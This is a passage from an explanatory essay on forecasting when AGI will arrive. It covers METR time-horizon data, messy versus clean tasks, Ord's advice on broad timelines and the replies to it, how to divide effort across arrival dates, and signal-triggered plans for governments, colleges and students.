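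In this made-up example, half the tasks of each length are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours.

| Length of task | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Average | Average if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 96% | 73% | 73% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 92% | 58% | 53% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 84% | 45% | 28% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 71% | 36% | 8% |

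The average success rate falls more slowly than it would with a constant failure rate, even though the agent does not improve during a task. By eight hours, nearly all the successes come from easy tasks.

Repeated attempts at the same task help to tell the two explanations apart. An agent that succeeds half the time would succeed twice in a row on a quarter of tasks if tasks of the same length were equally hard, and on half of them if it could always do some tasks and never do others. METR's data look more like the second case. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83% of cases an AI's attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

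After allowing for such differences, Zhao found no good evidence that the failure rate falls during a task. For the five leading models in METR's older data, the rate seemed to rise. These results depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm, and in the newer data they change with how METR obtained the human completion times. A rising rate could also just mean that tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people. Researchers would have to cut the same task to several lengths and run each version many times to settle the question.

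The 83% is the more useful number for a forecaster. It means most failures are due to the particular task rather than bad luck, so an agent that fails a task today will probably fail it again tomorrow.

People don't complete every long task either. In METR's data, they succeeded on about 50% of tasks that take an hour and a half and more than 20% of tasks that take 12 hours, where Ord's formula predicts about 0.4%. The difference may be because people recover from mistakes better than AI does, or only because the data mix stronger and weaker engineers. In either case, a definition of AGI that compares AI with people doesn't require 99% success on tasks where people manage 20%.

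### Which failures matter for which definition

A failure counts against a forecast only if AGI, as the forecaster defines it, would have to succeed at that task.

| Failure | Definitions it counts against | Definitions it barely affects |
|---|---|---|
| Robots can't do household chores | Every task; Metaculus's "general" AI | Most cognitive work; the automated coder |
| Agents run shops badly | Most cognitive work; the LEAP panel's AGI | The automated coder |
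| Models invent facts | Most cognitive work; the LEAP panel's AGI | The automated coder, where tests catch many inventions |
| Models can't write prize-winning novels | Amodei's powerful AI; every task | Most cognitive work |

Transformative AI is the hardest to rule out with a list of failures. An AI that doubled the pace of technological progress would qualify even if it couldn't run a café. Someone who expects AI to reach that point by automating AI research should give the most weight to failures in choosing experiments and interpreting results.

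Time horizons vary widely between kinds of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual work on a computer, partly because models are poor at interpreting images. It put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

A gap of 40 to 100 times is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If performance on visual work also doubled every four months, it would trail software by about two years, which would hardly matter to a forecast for the 2030s. If it doubled only once a year, it would need five to seven years to reach software's current level.

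### Progress on clean and messy tasks

The same calculation applies to messy work, but nobody knows which pace to use. The best direct evidence is several years of METR results. METR scored its tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as unclear goals or a situation that changes while the agent is working, and found that agents did worse on the messier tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model at the time succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that this should have been METR's main result. But the models were improving at a similar rate on both halves, according to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

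If that held for all messy work, the gap would delay AGI by a fixed time and the trend on clean tasks would still be a good guide. The finding doesn't show that it does, because even METR's messier tasks were fairly tidy. They averaged about 3 out of 16 for messiness, whereas the researchers thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The models also dated from early 2025 or before, when companies had only begun to spend heavily on reinforcement learning. That training favours work a computer can check, so it could have widened the gap since.

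Newer tests don't settle the question because they have no common unit. In about a year, the final balance in the vending machine simulation and the odds of success on the Remote Labor Index each rose roughly tenfold, while METR's time horizons rose about eightfold. These increases don't show that messy work is catching up, since gains in money, odds and hours can't be compared directly.

Hours of human time aren't a perfectly even scale of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that METR's tasks get hardly any harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The measurements are also becoming more sensitive to mistakes as models run out of difficult tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions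 on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. At the current pace, AI progress makes up that difference in less than six weeks, so the correction barely affects a forecast of AGI, but it could easily change which of two rival models seems to be ahead.

A deeper problem is that companies can train on any test a computer can grade. METR acknowledges in its January post that, to avoid overstating real-world ability, its staff would in effect have to design more realistic training tasks than the AI companies do. People can grade messier work, but they are slow and expensive, and some results, such as whether a shop's new strategy was wise, take months to appear.

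A better experiment would test agents on two versions of each task. In the clean version, an agent might receive the sales figures and instructions to reorder whatever is running low. In the messy one, it would have to find the figures in old emails, notice that a supplier had closed and decide whether the product was worth selling. Researchers would time people on both versions, have people grade the results and repeat the test with each new generation of models. If the messy horizon stayed a constant fraction of the clean one, forecasters could add a fixed delay to the dates they get from software. If that fraction kept shrinking, they would have to forecast messy work separately.

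## How to plan when the date is uncertain

Governments, employers and students have to make decisions long before any experiment narrows the range of dates. Ord's Forethought essay, *Broad Timelines*, explains how they should do this. His median forecast for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 2029 to 2126. In this forecast, transformative AI means AI that could take over the world and is doubling the pace of progress.

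Ord thinks everyone's distribution should have roughly this shape. Well-informed people disagree about the date, so anyone who names a narrow range has to assume most of the others are wrong. Many of these people, including Kokotajlo, give wide ranges themselves. The far end of Ord's range matters little, since hardly any decision today depends on whether AI arrives in 2070 or 2120.

### Ord's advice

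Ord warns policymakers not to treat uncertainty as permission to believe whichever plausible date they like. He compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts say it might not. He also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to clear up, because it probably won't until events are under way, and by then a government could manage only crude, hurried responses.

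In July he said the mayor should instead prepare for both an early and a late eruption. The volcano may erupt within a year, which is too soon to build earthworks that would divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan. But it may also stay quiet for ten years, which is long enough to build the earthworks, so the town should start on them too.

For AI, the equivalent of the evacuation plan is hedging against early arrival, when the world would be least prepared. Ord recommends putting more effort into preparing for early dates than their probability alone would justify. He thinks governments, academics and civil society do too little of this. He suspects that people who already work on AI safety may be betting on an early date rather than just hedging against one.

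If AGI arrives late, the world will have changed by then. By 2035, the United States will be in the presidential term after next, today's leading AI companies may have collapsed, and China may make its own advanced chips. Ord therefore advises against relying too heavily on plans that fit only today's companies and technology. He also advises against making claims that would discredit the speaker if ten years passed without dramatic change.

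If AGI arrives late, slow projects also have time to grow. In 2009 Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate much of their income to effective charities. Seventeen years later it had more than 10,000 members. New research fields and careers in government can take as long to produce results.

Ord uses the example of a book, which needs about five years to have a real effect. He gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He once thought there was no time to write another book, but now thinks he overrated that argument. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain the best about half the time after they account for the chance that AI arrives early.

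### Whether most people should focus on early dates

Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, replied in the comments that most people should focus on early arrival. He thinks effort counts for more in that case because fewer people are working on the problem, the risks are higher, and it is easier to plan for a world that resembles today's. He also considers an early date quite likely, and puts the chance of fully automated AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. He expects work aimed at an early date to stay useful if AI comes late, more than work aimed at a late date would be useful if AI comes early.

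Part of his disagreement with Ord is about probabilities. Suppose someone has to choose between a quick project and a five-year project that is worthless if AI arrives first. The table shows how many times as valuable as the quick project the slow one must be, if it succeeds, to be the better choice. The last column assumes, for illustration, that the quick project does three times as much good if AI arrives within the five years.

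| Chance that AI arrives within five years | Quick project equally useful at any date | Quick project three times as useful if AI is early |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (Ord) | 1.25 times | 1.75 times |
| 50% (Greenblatt) | 2 times | 4 times |

The two men forecast different milestones, and fully automated research would probably come before Ord's transformative AI, so they disagree less than it looks in the table. Ord has said that a slow project may have 10 or even 100 times the impact of the alternative, which would justify it on any row of the table. But projects with that much more impact are rare, and people tend to overrate their own.

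MacAskill and Mia Taylor had already questioned the claim that effort counts for more if AI comes early. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), they compare worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is a good one, so each of them made rough guesses about dictatorship, war and the values of whoever holds power. On Taylor's numbers that future is worth 1.29 times as much in the 2035 case as in the 2027 case, and on MacAskill's 1.54 times. Aiming at 2027 therefore makes sense only if a person could reduce the risk of takeover by roughly 30% to 50% more in that case, leaving aside how likely each date is.

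MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet this condition. Funders probably don't, because money can't produce trained researchers within a year, so they should aim closer to 2035. More time also lets the field grow. The effective altruism community, which supplies much of the field's money and staff, has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year, and nine years at those rates would make it 2.4 to 7.5 times as large. MacAskill and Taylor tentatively favour even later dates for work that would improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups carried out with AI.

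They admit that estimating on a different day could have reversed the order. Their distinction between people and money is more convincing than the numbers because it depends only on how long it takes to train people and start organisations.

Another commenter thought that work aimed at early dates could do significant harm if AGI comes late. The commenter wrote that AI companies justify pushing ahead by saying that AGI may come soon and that they should be at the front to make it safe. That is a fair warning about building more powerful systems, but it doesn't count against better safety tests, which are also urgent if AGI is near.

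Ord accepts that work to prepare for early dates is more concrete and more neglected, but he objects to everyone making the same bet and would rather people specialise. He thinks someone who can achieve something now should keep at it, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years shouldn't abandon it because AI might arrive first.

### Dividing effort between dates

A government or a large funder can prepare for several dates at once, so it has to decide how to divide its effort among them. Suppose it sees a 20% chance that AI comes early, a 35% chance that it comes in a middle period, and a 45% chance that it comes late. It also judges that, compared with a late arrival, a unit of effort does 3 times as much good if AI comes early and 1.5 times as much if it comes in the middle period. These numbers are all invented, but the probabilities are close to Ord's if "early"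 means by the end of 2030 and "late" means after 2040.

The answer depends on how quickly extra effort loses its value. If returns diminish logarithmically, every doubling of effort adds the same benefit. For a period with probability *p*, value *v* and a share *x* of the effort, the expected benefit is *p* × *v* × log(*x*), and a little more effort adds benefit at a rate of *p* × *v* ÷ *x*. If this rate were higher for one period than for another, the planner could do better by shifting effort towards it. At the best division the rates are equal, which gives:

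best share for a period = (*p* × *v*) ÷ (sum of *p* × *v* over all periods)

| Arrival | Probability | Value of effort | Probability × value | Best share of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | 3 | 0.600 | 38% |
| Middle | 35% | 1.5 | 0.525 | 33% |
| Late | 45% | 1 | 0.450 | 29% |

With constant returns, the thousandth hour does as much good as the first, so all the effort should go to the early period, which has the highest product. That plan is fragile, because if the value of early effort were 2.6 instead of 3, its product would be 0.52 and the whole budget would move to the middle period. Under logarithmic returns, the same change lowers the early share only from 38% to 35%. Nobody can estimate these values accurately enough to tell 2.6 from 3, so a planner shouldn't commit the whole budget based on that difference.

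Logarithmic returns are a reasonable assumption when nobody knows how hard a problem is. If a solution is equally likely to need 10, 100 or 1,000 years of work, each tenfold increase in effort adds the same chance of success. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), by Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applies this reasoning to AI safety. In a related post, Cotton-Barratt argued that expected benefits should often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources used. The assumption fails for projects that are useless until they are finished, such as training to be a doctor, so an individual often has to choose one date to plan for and leave the others to somebody else.

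The shares also refer to everyone's combined effort. Suppose 60 of 100 AI safety specialists are working on early arrival, 25 on the middle period and 15 on late arrival. One more specialist would then do three times as much good working on late arrival as on early arrival (0.45 ÷ 15 against 0.60 ÷ 60). In a government where only 5 of 100 officials are working on early arrival and 60 on late arrival, one more official would do 16 times as much good working on early arrival as on late arrival. Ord can therefore tell governments to prepare more for early AI and specialists not to neglect late AI without contradicting himself.

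Cotton-Barratt used his colleagues' estimates to compare work on two cases: AI within 20 years and AI in the 50 years after that. By their median estimates, the early case was 0.22 times as likely as the late one, but it would receive a tenth as much total work, and present work on it was 1.5 times as relevant. Multiplying 0.22 by 10 and by 1.5 gives 3.3, so extra work on the early case was about three times as valuable. When he assumed instead that work today attracts more work later, extra work on the late case was about 1.5 times as valuable as extra work on the early one.

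The individual estimates also varied so much that using the lowest figure for each quantity changes the 3.3 to 0.12, and using the highest changes it to 153. The formula is useful for finding which guess a plan depends on, but it can't justify a share of exactly 38%.

### Plans that wait for a signal

Some precautions cost too much to take now, but a planner can prepare them and start when an agreed sign appears. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models how fast a philanthropist should spend, and allows for such a sign, a "fire alarm", shortly before AGI arrives. It still finds that funders who spend just over 1% of their money a year may do up to 40% worse than they could, so keeping nearly everything for the alarm is a poor plan.

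In April 2026, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* proposed a plan to support workers based on signals of disruption from AI. A summary, OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, describes cash, training and wage insurance that would expand automatically once disruption passed defined thresholds. Before that, the government would ensure that unemployment insurance, food aid and other existing programmes could cope with a surge in demand. OpenAI had received more than 400 responses by June.

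Many readers questioned OpenAI's motives, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a New Deal* (2026). Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* makes a more useful criticism of what would trigger help for workers. It objects that OpenAI would help those affected by "industry-specific displacement", which recalls the restrictive rules of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct American programme. A cleaner who lost work because an office replaced its staff with AI might struggle to prove the connection. A trigger based on general unemployment would include her, but it would also pay out in an ordinary recession.

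Anthropic sorts policy ideas by how severe the disruption is. If many people lose jobs or wages, it suggests more support for displaced workers and perhaps taxes on automation. If the change is faster and more dramatic, its ideas include sovereign wealth funds that give citizens a stake in AI revenue.

In September 2026 Anthropic added a scenario exercise, *What will our economic future look like?*, with three futures that depend on what AI can do and how quickly people adopt it. In the mildest, AI affects the economy about as much as the internet did. The exercise does not predict which future is most likely, as Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) reports, but Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark expects AI to improve very fast and spread more slowly. If it does spread fast, many workers could lose their jobs, but Clark thinks the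 extra tax revenue would help the government support them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). To plan with scenarios like these, someone has to decide what would signal that each one is happening and what to do in response.

A warning is useful only if it comes early enough to act on. If a law takes 18 months to pass and the warning comes six months before the harm, the government will be a year late. If parliament has already passed a law that takes effect when a set trigger is met, officials may need only weeks to act. The trigger shouldn't require certainty. A measure that costs $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of damage is worth taking once the damage is more than 10% likely.

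Outsiders can observe some of the possible signals much better than others.

| Signal | Can outsiders see it? | Decision it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment and wages | Yes, in official statistics | Expanding benefits | Changes only after people lose work |
| Share of freelance projects that AI completes to a client's standard | Yes, 21.25% in October 2026 | Hiring, automation, choice of training | Leaves out work that requires talking to the client |
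| An AI-run shop or café that makes a profit for a full year | Partly, since a displayed bank balance is not a full set of accounts | Automating whole jobs | Very few sites |
| METR's time horizons | Yes | Following AI's progress in software | The tasks are too easy for the best models |
| How much AI speeds up research inside AI companies | Only partly, since Anthropic removed key data from METR's report | Safety rules for the most advanced AI | The companies control the evidence |

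Job figures are the right trigger for benefits, which should help people who lose work whatever the cause. They would be a poor trigger for safety rules, because AI could be doing most of the research at an AI company before unemployment rose.

### Three planners

The table gives examples for a government, an organisation with a ten-year investment to make, and a person choosing what to study.

| Planner | Worth doing whatever the date | Prepare now and start on a signal | Costly to reverse |
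|---|---|---|---|
| Government writing law | Benefit offices that can handle a surge; independent tests of AI models | Larger benefits when unemployment passes a set level; orders to stop a release when tests find a serious danger | Rules that assume today's companies stay in the lead |
| Firm or school | Flexible space; staff who can check AI's work | Automation or new courses when AI passes a test on the organisation's own tasks | A specialised building; dismissing experienced staff |
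| Person choosing training | Skills that pay within a year or two; savings | A change of role when employers in the field hire far fewer beginners | Large debts for a narrow qualification; giving up a good career because of a forecast |

A government should pass laws granting the powers it may need before it needs them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes starting with transparency and independent evaluation, then extending to the authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. Transparency and evaluation impose a fairly small burden and are useful whenever AGI arrives. The authority to block a release is useful only if it already exists when an evaluator finds something alarming. The law should also require AI companies to tell a regulator how much AI is speeding up their research, because the public can't reliably observe the speedup. Erdil and Kokotajlo, who agree that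 society needs a workable plan, would probably accept much of this.

American controls on chip exports show how a policy can suit one date and backfire at another. They slow China down if AGI arrives soon. But by 2035, Ord points out, they will have given China 13 years of extra incentive to build its own chip industry, and China could end up ahead. Ord says the White House considered this when it drafted the controls, but was focused on earlier dates. A government can reduce this risk by setting a review date, although repealing the controls wouldn't undo what China had already built.

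A firm or school can often pay a little more to be able to change its plans later. Suppose a college wants premises to run a course for ten years. While there is demand, the course would bring in $2 million a year before the cost of the premises. The college can build for $10 million, or rent for $1.3 million a year and leave at any time. Suppose demand ends after two years if AGI arrives early, ends after six if it arrives in the middle period, and lasts all ten if it arrives late.

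| Arrival | Probability | Profit if the college builds | Profit if it rents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | −$6 million | $1.4 million |
| Middle | 35% | $2 million | $4.2 million |
| Late | 45% | $10 million | $7 million |
| Expected profit | | $4.0 million | $4.9 million |

Renting costs $3 million more over ten years, yet it has the higher expected profit and never makes a loss. Because adoption is slow, demand might last for years after AI could do the work, which would favour building. Building would also do better than the table shows if the college could use the space for other courses.

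The college or firm should choose the signal it will act on before it is under pressure to react. It might decide to redesign a course, or automate a department, once AI completes half of the freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index to a client's standard. If the odds of success keep rising about tenfold a year, the success rate will pass 50% around May 2027. If they rise about threefold a year, it will do so around the end of 2027. The true date could be later, but a plan that takes three years to prepare might not be ready in time. The organisation should also run a trial on its own work, because AI could reach 50% mainly by doing well on image and video projects.

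**A person choosing training** can compare how soon each option pays for itself. Suppose a one-year course costs $15,000 and raises income by $10,000 a year, and a four-year degree costs $100,000 and raises it by $25,000 a year. Someone who starts in January 2027 would recover the cost of the course by mid-2029 and of the degree by the end of 2034. Ord gives transformative AI about a 10% chance of arriving by the first date, and interpolating between his published estimates gives roughly 36% by the second. On those estimates, the course has almost a 90% chance of paying for itself before transformative AI arrives, and the degree has roughly a 64% chance.

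The degree can still be the better choice, since graduates earn more in every year after that, and some will keep their jobs for years after AI could replace them. The same calculation comes out much worse for a narrow qualification that takes ten years and leaves the student with large debts. An unsure student can start with courses that count towards several careers and specialise later.

The best signals for a student come from the field itself, such as how many beginners employers hire and whether those employers accept AI's work without an experienced person checking it. A famous expert's forecast is a much weaker reason to change course. A medical student who avoided radiology because of Hinton's 2016 forecast would have missed a profession that is still short of staff, and retraining later would have taken years.
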